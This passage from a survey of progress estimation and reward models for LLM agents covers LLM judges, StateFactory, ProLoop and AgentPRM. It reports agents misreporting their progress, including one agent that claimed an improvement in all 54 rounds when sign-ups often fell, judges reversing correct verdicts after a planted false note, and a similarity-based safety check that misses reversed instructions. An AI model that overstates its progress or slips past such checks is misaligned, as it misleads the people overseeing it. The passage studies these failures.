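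*BabelJudge* (2026) tests for length bias more directly by adding useless steps to a good trajectory and counting how often the judge prefers the longer version. This bias would be a particular problem for progress estimates, because an agent's score would rise as it opened one empty drawer after another, much as it does under the time baseline.

Earlier verdicts also influence judges. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to inspect the environment, then added a false note to the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite verdict from the one the judge gave without the note. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

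In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but then followed the note and marked the attempt as failed. This was typical of the two Claude models in the study, which investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it in 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals.

A note claiming that an error was present had far more effect than a note requesting a check for one, and a claim from an expert had more effect than one from another language model. Judges that keep a running summary are probably affected in a similar way. If the summary includes earlier scores, each new prompt contains a verdict that the judge may tend to agree with.

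### Do newer models judge better?

Language models now agree with people more often than they used to. With maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identifies the subgoal of a step in *OSWorld-Pro* 97.0% of the time, compared with 98.4% for humans. It comes within 3.3 points of humans when judging whether the agent has completed the subgoal. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) uses the same three labels as AgentProcessBench and finds that GPT-5.5 agrees with people more often than GPT-5.4 does. Smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini still do worse.

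A newer model is not always a better judge, though. *OSReward* (2026) compares 27 judges of computer-use runs on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lead, but GPT-5 ranks above both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

The evidence on biases is less complete. Advani's judges all date from 2024 or 2025, so his figures may overstate the problem for current models. Brown and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, and found that susceptibility to the false note did not track capability. The Claude models reversed themselves more often after longer investigations, while the two open-weight judges did so less often.

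The way agents report their own progress has also changed. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents on τ²-bench end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage of the task, then checked the tags against the state of the environment.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 87% of the time before they had changed anything and after the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between, when they mostly named a stage that the task had already passed. Newer models mostly identify the middle stages correctly but are slow to report that the task is complete. GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint, once the researchers removed extra formatting around its tags, but at only 48% of checkpoints after completion. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also had trouble after completion, and their errors there always named an earlier stage.

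Numerical self-reports also have problems. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77% but succeeded 31% of the time. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) found that the average progress percentages reported by its baseline agents differed by less than two points between successful and failed attempts. A small gap can be correct early on, when both attempts may have got equally far, but an average gap this close to zero makes the percentages of little help in choosing between attempts. The baseline agents used small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

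A stronger model cannot make up for evidence missing from the log. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website to increase sign-ups from simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. A stronger model then judged the edits from the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, but without the sign-up counts. It accepted 40% of the edits that did not help and rejected about 38% of those that did.

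The judge's mistakes were reasonable. For example, it approved of a short customer endorsement above the sign-up button, which sounds like good advice but reduced sign-ups in this simulation. On a second task, where success meant meeting five written requirements checkable in the files, the same judge accepted no unproductive edits. The experiment was small, with three repetitions of six rounds for each arrangement, but the contrast between the tasks matches the TextWorld results, where the judge also did well when the text contained everything it needed to check the requirements.

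## How can an estimate be tied to what changes in the environment?

A prompted judge infers the goal and the current state again at every step before giving a score. Another approach is to write descriptions of both and compute the score by comparing them. The score can then change only when one of the descriptions changes, and a person can check which part changed. In StateFactory, the zero-shot method of Shen and colleagues, a language model writes the descriptions and a much smaller embedding model computes the score.

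### Writing down the state and the goal

StateFactory stores the state as a list of objects. Each object has an identity, such as "potato 1", and a set of attributes. Each attribute has a short name and a value written as a full sentence; for example, "location" might have the value "The potato is on countertop 3."

After each action, a program runs three prompts:

1. The first contains the task, the action, the new observation, the previous state and the previous goal state. The model lists the objects that matter to the task and quotes the phrase in the observation that supports each description. An object missing from the observation keeps its old description.
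2. The second merges this list with the record from earlier steps and removes anything irrelevant or out of date.
3. The third produces the goal state, which lists what must be true at the moment of success.

The method keeps old descriptions, so its state can include facts missing from the current observation. When the agent in the hot-potato task reaches the microwave, the observation describes only the closed microwave, but the state still lists the potato in the agent's hand.

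The goal state is meant to stay nearly fixed. Before the first action, the model translates the whole instruction into final conditions. For the hot-potato task, the goal state should contain one object, a potato that is hot and on the dining table. The model must not delete a condition once the agent has met it, and it must not add inferred prerequisites, such as standing at the microwave.

The prompt allows the model to make only two kinds of change. Once the agent has seen a suitable object, the model replaces the general term with the specific one ("potato" becomes "potato 1"). Shen and colleagues call this anchoring. If the instruction has stages, the model may add the next stage when the previous one is complete.

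It makes sense to leave prerequisites out of the goal state because many of them are no longer true at the end of the task. The agent has to stand at the microwave to heat the potato, but it finishes at the dining table. If the goal state included "the agent is at the microwave", the score would fall when the agent carried the hot potato away and would never reach 1.

### Turning two descriptions into a number

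An embedding model converts text into a list of numbers. StateFactory's default model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers for each text. The similarity of two texts, written sim below, is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The program first measures how well the attributes of a goal object k match those of an object i in the current state:

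ψ(k, i) = (1/|A_k|) Σ sim(v_k, v_i)

A_k is the set of attributes that the goal requires of object k, and |A_k| is the size of that set. For each attribute, v_k is the required value and v_i is the value of the corresponding attribute in the state. The goal and state descriptions may use different names for the same attribute, so the program pairs each goal attribute with the state attribute whose name is most similar.

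It then multiplies the attribute match by the similarity of the two identities, d_k and d_i, and keeps the best candidate:

r_k = max over i of [sim(d_k, d_i) × ψ(k, i)]

Because of the multiplication, a hot bread roll on the dining table earns little credit for a hot potato, and neither does a cold potato in the sink. The final score is the mean over the K objects in the goal state:

r = (1/K) Σ r_k

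The table shows a worked example for the hot-potato task, in which all the similarities are invented. After anchoring, the identity match is 1, and there is only one goal object, so the score is the average of the two attribute matches.

| Action | Potato in the extracted state | Temperature match | Location match | Score | Benchmark label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to countertop, see potato | On countertop | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
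| Take potato | In hand | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Walk to microwave | In hand | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Heat potato | Hot, in hand | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Walk to dining table | Hot, in hand | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Put potato down | Hot, on dining table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before the agent finds the potato, the best candidate is some other object. If it is the dining table, with an identity match of 0.25 and an attribute match of 0.40, the score is 0.10. The score then rises when the agent finds the potato, when it heats it and when it puts it down. The score stays the same when the agent walks to the microwave, because walking changes the agent's location but neither of the potato's attributes. The label still rises from 0.33 to 0.50 during the walk because it counts the expert's steps.

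A potato that meets neither condition still scores 0.50 because of overlap in wording. "The potato is on the countertop" resembles "The potato is on the dining table", although only the dining table meets the condition. The temperature match is 0.40 because the state has no temperature yet, so the program pairs the goal's temperature with the only attribute available, the location.

This overlap can make the benchmark result better or worse. Suppose the agent in the failed run never sees a potato and its score stays at 0.10. The pooled EPIC distance for the two runs is then 0.11, compared with 0.21 for an exact count of the conditions met, because the labels also give credit for finding the potato. But if the failing agent happens to pass the right countertop on its first step, StateFactory keeps a record of the potato and the score stays at 0.50 to the end. The distance then rises to 0.25,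 close to the 0.285 that StateFactory actually gets on AlfWorld.

Both problems are worse in BlocksWorld. In one task, red starts on orange and orange on blue, and the goal is red on blue and blue on orange. The expert spends the first four of eight steps taking the pile apart, so the label reaches 0.50 before the agent has met either condition. An exact count of the conditions met would have a pooled distance of about 0.31 on this task and its paired failure. All the blocks are also visible from the start, so a failing agent gets full credit for finding them. These two effects probably explain much of StateFactory's distance of 0.427 in BlocksWorld, its worst result.

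Shen and colleagues publish a trace of an agent whose task is to look at a CD under a desk lamp. The score rises by 0.29 when the agent finds the CD, by 0.02 when it finds the lamp, by 0.22 when it turns the lamp on and by 0.12 when it picks up the CD. The largest gain, 0.31, comes when the agent walks back to the desk where it first saw the CD. Neither the CD nor the lamp has changed, and the goal state is the same as before, so the model must have reworded its description of the current state. The score therefore follows changes in the environment only as closely as that description does.

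### Which parts of the method matter?

Shen and colleagues tested four versions of the state description, ranging from the environment's raw text to the full method. The table gives the EPIC distance for each.

| State description | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Filtered text | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
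| Sentences grouped by object | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The overall distances correspond to correlations of about 0.35, 0.63, 0.76 and 0.82. Raw text does slightly worse than the time baseline. In BlocksWorld, the correlation between raw-text scores and the labels is about −0.55, so failures mostly score higher than successes. This may be because a failing agent leaves the blocks stacked, and a sentence describing stacked blocks resembles the goal. During most of a successful run, the blocks are on the table or in the agent's hand.

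Filtering produces the largest improvement. It keeps only the sentences relevant to the task, so a change in one of them has more effect on the embedding. Grouping the sentences by object helps on average, but two thirds of that gain comes from BlocksWorld, and in AlfWorld the error rises slightly. Separating the attributes then helps in every environment, because in a sentence such as "The blue mug is on the table", both the colour and the location affect the embedding, which makes a change of location harder to detect.

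Inferring the goal from the instruction gave a distance of 0.30, only slightly worse than the 0.28 from using the final state of the expert's run as the goal. That final state may include details the task never required, which could be why the inferred goal does better in TextWorld, at 0.20 against 0.22.

The choice of language model matters far more:

| Language model | Distance with StateFactory | Distance as a judge |
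|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.58 | 0.424 (immediate), 0.349 (reasoning first) |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 0.55 | – |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 0.41 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.36 | 0.324 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.30 | 0.322 |

In this comparison, StateFactory therefore beats a prompted judge only with gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, and only in the version with separate attributes. The judge does better with Qwen3-14B and with gpt-oss-20b at low effort, probably because StateFactory needs accurate details and carries a mistake in one description over to later steps, whereas the judge needs only the gist of the log. The trend suggests that stronger models would widen StateFactory's lead, but none were tested. StateFactory also runs three prompts after each action, compared with one for the judge.

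Four of the five embedding models gave overall distances between 0.30 and 0.33, and the fifth, embeddinggemma-300m, gave 0.45. Shen and colleagues explain this difference with a separate test, in which the embedding model has to place a description closer to its paraphrase than to a different or contradictory description. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The weakest model was right 67% of the time, and the others 76% to 83%.

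The paper concludes that accuracy on this test strictly tracks the quality of the scores, but the four better models rank differently on the two measures. The default model was also chosen partly from these benchmark results, though this can't have inflated its result much, because the runner-up is only 0.01 behind.

### Errors in the extracted state

The rule that unseen objects stay the same is safe in these five environments, where little happens unless the agent causes it. In other settings it would often be wrong, because a real hot potato cools on the way to the table, and a product can sell out while a shopper reads about another one. StateFactory would still base its reward estimate on the old state until an observation contradicted it.

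Later observations don't reveal every error. Suppose the microwave fails to heat the potato, but the model writes "hot" because heating was the last action. Nothing the agent sees on the way to the dining table shows the potato's temperature, so the error remains to the end. Asking the model to quote its evidence should make this error less common.

Even a direct observation may not correct an agent's belief. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 cases in AlfWorld in which a trained agent's reasoning ignored what it had just seen. In their example, an agent sees a knife on the table and then goes to look for a knife. At three points in the agent's log, they added a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

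Before the action, the agents favoured neither answer. After the action, but before seeing the result, they strongly favoured the wrong one. Seeing the result changed this only slightly, and on average they still favoured the wrong answer. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the log, the agents answered correctly and completed more tasks. The researchers picked cases where an agent had ignored an observation, so the result explains how the error happens but not how often it occurs.

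One remedy is to have the agent predict the result of its action, compare the prediction with the observation, and only then update a written summary of the world. In unfamiliar AlfWorld tasks, this method raised the success rate of a prompted DeepSeek V3.2 agent from 47.6% to 49.8%, and that of a small agent trained with GRPO from 70.8% to 79.1%. StateFactory could include the same comparison in its first prompt.

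Another risk is that the model may copy the goal into the current state. The first prompt includes the previous goal state to indicate which objects matter, but also labels it a "forbidden source" of facts. If the model still copies "The potato is hot" into the current state, the score rises although nothing has happened, and the carry-over rule then preserves the false entry.

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence that language models make this kind of mistake. They gave 12 models a household task and a list of the objects in the room, and asked them to state the goal in symbolic form. Some of the lists lacked objects that the task mentioned. When none of the required objects were in the room, 37.6% of the objects in Llama 3.3 70B's goals did not exist there, compared with 1.5% for the unmodified prompts. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 6.0%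 and 0%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and wrote goals rather than states, so the rates do not apply directly to StateFactory. The mistake is similar, though, because in both cases the model has to distinguish what the instruction mentions from what is actually present.

### Errors in the comparison

Embedding models can place texts with opposite meanings close together. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a safety check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two instructions had a similarity of 0.96. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Their similarities ranged from 0.83 to almost 1, while those of 15 faithful rewrites ranged from 0.87 to 0.99.

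Embedding similarity depends heavily on wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but a paraphrase replaces most of the words, so a reversal can score as more similar to the original than a paraphrase does. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the best two of nine embedding set-ups separated them fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. His test sets are small, and one person labelled them. *Sentence Smith* (2025) reports a related weakness in embedding models, where reversing whether a statement is true caused errors in 29% of cases.

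StateFactory can have this problem because its values are full sentences. "The potato is cold" and "The potato is hot" differ by one word. Suppose their similarity is 0.80. When the agent finds the potato and learns that it is cold, the score is 0.70, compared with 0.50 in the earlier table, where the temperature was unknown. The agent gets an extra 0.20 for discovering that a condition is not met. Heating the potato then raises the score by 0.10 instead of 0.30.

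A classifier with separate categories for "not yet known" and "wrong" avoids this. *ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also records a desired state and a current state, but labels each desired condition as supported, unresolved or contradicted. If the potato should be hot, that condition is unresolved when the temperature is unknown and contradicted when the potato has cooled. A subgoal is complete when every condition is supported. If any condition is contradicted, or the last action was invalid, the agent gets a prompt to correct its course.

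The classifier is a small network on top of a frozen embedding model. It takes as input the embeddings of the condition and the state, along with their difference and product, so it can learn which differences matter. On 134 unseen AlfWorld tasks, an agent built on Qwen3-14B succeeded 96.5% of the time with this classifier and 86.6% of the time when a language model judged the same written states directly. This suggests that the agent needs a good way to compare the state with the condition, as well as a good description of the state.

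However, the classifier needs training data. Zou and colleagues had a larger language model label pairs of conditions and states from AlfWorld's training tasks, and people checked a sample of the labels. The method is therefore partly supervised, and its results are little evidence of how well the classifier would work on a website. The method also assigns each subgoal to one of three categories instead of giving it a graded score, although the share of supported conditions could serve as one.

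### Goals that are not lists of attributes

Some goals don't fit the object-and-attribute format well. For example, a WebShop task asks for a gluten-free packaged meal that costs less than 50 dollars. The expert buys pasta for $24.99, while the failing agent chooses an item for $100. Checking the limit requires comparing the two amounts, but the embedding model only measures how much "The price is $100" resembles "The price is lower than 50 dollars". Changed quantities were also among the errors that the safety check Frias tested handled worst. The language model could compare the amounts while writing the state, but a simple program could do it more reliably.

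Counting is another difficulty. If the task is to put two mugs on a shelf, the goal state contains two mugs, and the program finds the best match for each separately, so one mug on the shelf could satisfy both. Anchoring solves this if the language model ties the two goal objects to different mugs, but the formula doesn't require this.

When a task has ordered stages, the score can fall just as the agent completes one. Suppose the goal state contains only the first stage and the agent has just completed it, so the score is 1. If the model then adds an object for the second stage with a match of 0.30, the score, which is the mean match, drops to 0.65. An agent rewarded for increases in the score would lose reward for finishing the first stage. Listing every stage at the start, as the prompt also asks, avoids the drop, but a final state doesn't record whether the agent completed the stages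 in the right order.

Other goals are about the whole attempt, such as never opening a certain file. The current state may look perfect even after the agent has broken such a rule. Others are about quality, such as writing a clear summary. "The summary is clear" is easy to write as an attribute, but then the language model is judging quality in the first prompt, and the method has the same weakness as a prompted judge. If software can test a condition directly, as with acceptance checks on a code repository, that condition needs neither a judge nor an embedding.

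### Calculating the reward from symbols

An older approach uses a fixed set of symbols so that the reward is an exact function of the state. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) combines this with a learned world model based on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that compresses images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action.

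DreamerV3 normally learns to predict the reward straight from its internal state, which ties the prediction to the task it trained on. Tamassia and colleagues add a step in between. A small network uses the internal state to estimate the probability of each value of some chosen properties, such as the agent's coordinates. A rule written by the user then turns those properties into a reward:

p(r | z, h) = Σ p(r | s) p(s | z, h)

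Here z and h make up the internal state, s is a possible set of property values, and the sum runs over all such sets. In a grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, the expected reward is the probability that the agent is in the goal's column times the probability that it is in the goal's row. If the network estimates these at 0.9 and 0.8, the expected reward is 0.72.

The user moves the goal by changing two numbers in the rule. The world model needs no further training because the environment still responds to actions in the same way.

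The experiments used five environments: two grids of rooms seen from above, two sets of rooms in 3D, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. After training on one goal, the model had to plan for a new one with a search limited to 256 expansions per step. It succeeded in 75.6% of 135 attempts when every training state was labeled with its correct properties, and in 69.6% when only a few important states were labeled. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded 79.3% of the time, so most of the failures come from the limited search rather than the learned model. But in the larger 3D rooms, the learned model never reached the most distant goals.

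Symbols remove some of StateFactory's problems. "Hot" and "cold" are different values, and a price limit is an inequality. The probabilities also have a clear meaning, unlike a similarity of 0.60 between two locations. But the user has to choose the properties in advance. If the properties include a potato's temperature but not whether it is clean, no rule can reward washing it. StateFactory can add an attribute for cleanliness when an instruction calls for one, and it needs no training in the environment.

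The rewards in these experiments are 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so they also aren't progress estimates. In Sokoban, the properties are the box positions, so walking up to a box earns nothing, much like walking to the microwave. The method would allow a graded rule, such as the average probability that each box is on its target. That would reward partial success, but still not walking up to a box.

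Both methods depend on an accurate description. Without labels for the properties, the network can learn any code that predicts the training reward, and a new rule applied to that code would give wrong results. With labels for only a few states, the network may output one of those states even when the agent is somewhere else. For example, if the new goal is the centre of a room and the network classifies a corner as the centre, the agent gets its reward in the corner. Tamassia and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising overconfident predictions during training.

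## How are supervised progress predictors trained?

Most supervised predictors are language models with an extra layer, called a head, that outputs one number. They take the goal and the prefix as input, and a sigmoid function often maps the output to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model to bring its output r close to a label y, usually by minimising either the squared error (r − y)² or the cross-entropy −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r).

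Getting the labels is the hard part. People can supply them, but PRM800K, the best-known set for mathematics, took 800,000 human judgements of single steps, and *The Horizon Gap* describes most later work as an attempt to avoid that expense. Human labels can also contain errors. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) points out that PRM800K's annotators qualified if they agreed with reference labels more than 75% of the time.

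### Monte Carlo labels

A Monte Carlo label estimates the value of a step by counting how often the policy succeeds from the state that follows it. A program returns the agent to that state several times and lets the policy continue to the end each time. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled steps of mathematical solutions this way, with eight continuations per step and no human annotators.

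Suppose the agent in the hot-potato task has just picked up the potato, and five of eight continuations succeed. The soft label is 5/8, or 0.625. The hard label is 1, because at least one continuation succeeded. *Math-Shepherd* used hard labels for training, which made scoring an ordinary text-prediction task, with one token for "has potential" and another for "no potential". *ReARTeR* (2025) sets the label to 1 only if more than half of the continuations succeed.

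Hard labels discard a lot of information when the policy can sometimes complete the task. The mediocre policy in the first section's example has a 30% chance of success before it takes any action. With 16 continuations, at least one succeeds 99.7% of the time, so nearly every step of the task would get the label 1.

Soft labels keep the differences, but they are noisy. In the same example, picking up the potato raises the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.60. With 16 continuations from each state, the standard error of that difference is about 0.17, more than three times the difference. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take about 780 continuations from each state. A predictor can average out some of this noise over many similar steps, but *SCAN* (2025) reports that models tend to overfit the noise quickly.

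Monte Carlo labels also measure the chance of success rather than correctness. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares them with labels from people and from an LLM judge. On ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first mistake in a solution, human labels gave the best predictor with the least data (264,000 examples), and Monte Carlo labels gave the worst with the most. But when the predictors had to pick the best of eight answers, the one trained on Monte Carlo labels beat the one trained on human labels. A possible explanation is that a flawed step gets a high Monte Carlo label when the policy usually recovers from it, which is wrong for finding mistakes but reasonable for predicting success.

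### Temporal-difference labels

Temporal-difference (TD) learning needs no extra continuations. It labels each step with the predictor's own estimate at a later step, and only the last step's label comes from the environment.

Suppose a half-trained predictor outputs 0.60 after the agent heats the potato and 0.40 after it walks to the dining table. The agent then puts the potato down and succeeds. The label for the walk is therefore 1, and the label for heating is 0.40, the estimate after the walk. Training on these labels raises the estimate for the walk, perhaps to 0.80, which becomes the label for heating on the next pass. Each further pass extends the effect of the success to the label of one earlier step.

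The labels take little compute to produce and vary less than the outcome of a single attempt, but they contain the predictor's errors. The 0.40 in the example was too low, so the first update moved the estimate for heating in the wrong direction.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair records only which of two prefixes or actions is better. The pair can come from people, from Monte Carlo estimates that differ by some minimum amount, or from any rule that can rank two attempts. Zheng and colleagues give the standard loss:

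loss = −log σ(f(u) − f(v))

Here u is the better prefix, v is the worse one, f is the predictor's raw score and σ is the sigmoid function. If f(u) = 1.2 and f(v) = 0.4, the predictor assigns a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 to the right order, and the loss is 0.37. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.17.

Adding 5 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so training on pairs doesn't determine a scale. The scores are also comparable only between the kinds of prefixes that were paired. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) shows how far scores can drift across other prefixes. Its predictor ranks unfinished runs of coding agents that have all reached the same step. On one run for each of 500 software tasks, the mean score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the runs and their final outcomes were the same. The cross-entropy against those outcomes rose from 0.755 to 3.514,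 while a constant guess of 0.5 would have scored 0.693. The paper concludes that the predictor can compare candidates of equal length but can't serve as a general process reward model.

### Position in a demonstration

The easiest labels to get come from a step's position in an expert's solution. In RewardPrediction, for example, heating the potato is the fourth of six steps, so its label is 4/6, or 0.67. Each step raises the label by the same amount.

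*ProgRM* (2025) is a progress predictor for agents that operate a phone. Its training labels are meant to count only the steps that matter. An algorithm compares successful attempts at the same task and extracts the longest sequence of actions that they share in the same order, which the paper calls a recipe. For example, if one successful agent opens a cabinet before finding the potato and another visits the toaster on the way to the microwave, the recipe is the expert's six steps. Each recipe step raises the progress label by a sixth, and any other action gets the same label as the last recipe step before it.

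The recipe can also label failed attempts. An agent that finds the potato, takes it and then opens two drawers gets labels of 0.17, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33, whereas RewardPrediction would discard the attempt or label it 0 throughout. But the label never falls, so an agent that throws the potato away keeps its 0.33. The recipe also needs several successes at each training task.

*ProgRM* tested its labels on WikiHow, a set of phone tasks in which the environment gives rewards at milestones. A predictor trained on recipe labels had an average error of 0.126 on key steps, compared with 0.036 for one trained on the milestones. The recipes are therefore a usable but less precise substitute for milestones.

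Where a task has a formal description, a planning program can replace the expert. Pisano and Navigli had a planner grade random and optimal actions in 11 puzzle and transport domains:

| Action | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | Lifting a block that has another on top |
| Leads to a dead end | 0.25 | Pushing a Sokoban box into a corner |
| Must be undone | 0.50 | Stacking a block that has to move again |
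| Possible but not optimal | 0.75 | Taking a longer route |
| Optimal | 1 | The next step of a shortest plan |

They labelled 984,974 steps on ordinary processors, without using a language model. The labels are exact, but they measure the quality of each action rather than the agent's progress. The first step of a perfect plan gets a label of 1, although the agent has barely started. They also used only problems with short solutions, about eight steps on average, because models learn poorly from very long ones.

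### AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues built AgentPRM to learn both the action value, their "promise", and the advantage, their "progress".

The promise term is the ordinary squared error between the predictor's output Q_t, its estimate after action t, and the label Q̂_t. The progress term compares the changes between neighbouring steps:

L = ½(Q_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(Q_t − Q_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

The second term assumes that the environment is deterministic and gives no reward before the end. The value of a state then equals the value of the action that led to it, so the advantage is Q_t − Q_{t−1}. The equality holds only approximately on a live website, where the same click can have different results.

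Suppose the labels for two steps are 0.50 and 0.70. One predictor outputs 0.60 and 0.80, and another outputs 0.60 and 0.60. Both are off by 0.10 at each step, so their promise losses are equal. The first predictor gets the increase of 0.20 right, so its progress loss is 0. The second predicts no increase, so its progress loss is 0.04. With β at 1, as in the experiments, that is eight times its promise loss on either step.

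The labels come from generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a form of TD learning that looks many steps ahead:

δ_t = r_t + γQ_t − Q_{t−1}

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Q̂_t = Q_{t−1} + Â_t

The residual δ_t measures how much the estimate changed at step t, r_t is the reward, and γ is again the discount. The parameter λ, which Xi and colleagues set to 0.95, controls the weight given to later residuals. The label for the last action is the outcome.

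The table applies this to an invented attempt, with γ = 1. The final residual treats the estimate after the end of the task as 0, as is usual, to keep a success from counting twice.

| Action | Current estimate | Label if the attempt succeeds | Label if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take potato | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Heat potato | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Walk to dining table | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
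| Put potato down | not used | 1.00 | 0 |

If the attempt succeeds, the residuals from the heating step on are +0.10, −0.20 and +0.60. The advantage is 0.10 − 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.9025 × 0.60, or 0.45, and adding the earlier estimate of 0.50 gives 0.95.

With λ this high, the labels stay close to the outcome of the attempt. When n steps remain, the outcome has a weight of 0.95^n, and the predictor's own estimates make up the rest. In WebShop, where Xi and colleagues allow six rounds, the outcome's weight is at least 77% even for the first action. In a task of 20 rounds, it can fall to 38%. No single label is a good estimate of the chance of success, so the predictor has to average over many attempts at each task.

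### AgentPRM's data and results

Xi and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 300 expert trajectories to act as agents. They then had each agent attempt every training task 16 times and trained the predictor on those attempts for up to five epochs, recomputing the labels from the predictor's current estimates during training.

The predictor was tested in three environments: WebShop, the grid world BabyAI, and TextCraft, where the agent crafts Minecraft items from recipes. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent with a beam search that keeps eight states and tries eight actions from each. WebShop and TextCraft figures are success rates, and BabyAI figures are average rewards, all on a scale of 100.

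| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned agent, no search) | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Value model with the outcome copied to every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM's gains over the other scorers are large in WebShop and TextCraft. In BabyAI, its lead over the value model is 0.7 points on 90 tasks, which is too small to mean much. Widening the search in WebShop improved AgentPRM's result from 61.0, with two states and two actions, to 76.0, while the value model's peaked at 59.0 and then declined.

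On WebShop, AgentPRM's labels are close to copies of each attempt's outcome, so the progress term probably accounts for much of the gain. Removing the term lowered performance under every sampling strategy Xi and colleagues tried. It may work partly by smoothing the score, since neighbouring labels in a short attempt differ by only a few hundredths and the term therefore discourages sudden jumps.

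Xi and colleagues also compared their TD labels with Monte Carlo labels, which they made by running 16 continuations from every step of one attempt per task. The first column gives the number of tokens the agent generated for the Monte Carlo labels, relative to the TD labels.

| Task | Tokens for Monte Carlo | Best of 64, Monte Carlo | Best of 64, TD | Beam search, Monte Carlo | Beam search, TD |
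|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.9× | 72.0 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 2.8× | 93.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.5× | 65.0 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 73.4 |

The TD labels took fewer resources to produce and worked better in every case. However, the Monte Carlo labels were hard labels, which are nearly all 1 on tasks that the agent can often solve, and they covered one attempt per task instead of 16. Soft labels on more varied attempts might have narrowed the gap.

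The paper's headline claim is that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as its baselines. This figure compares how many attempts the agent has to sample in best-of-N selection to reach a given success rate. The saving in labelling is smaller, at 1.5 to 2.8 times, as the table shows.

### The model trained on RewardPrediction

Shen and colleagues trained a simpler predictor for comparison with StateFactory. They added a scalar head to Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained it on preference pairs in which one trajectory has a higher reward than the other. The input is the goal followed by the actions and observations in order, up to 8,192 tokens. The model scores each prefix independently.

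They collected 35,000 pairs for each of the five environments and trained one model per environment, plus a sixth on all 175,000 pairs. They trained the models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them.

| Training data | Epochs | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| TextWorld | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| ScienceWorld | 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
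| BlocksWorld | 3 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| WebShop | 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| All five | 2 | 4 | 20 | 80 |

The GPUs were a mix of A6000s and A100s, so the last column is only a rough comparison. All of these training runs are small by the standards of language models. The labels also took little effort to produce, because they came from expert and random runs.

The ranking loss only rewards putting the two scores in the right order, so it does not teach the model that progress should rise by equal amounts. Once the scores are in the right order and far apart, the loss is nearly zero. If most pairs compare an expert's attempt with a random one, the model can also do well by recognising purposeful behaviour, without tracking how far the attempt has got.

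### The critic of the Vision Language World Model

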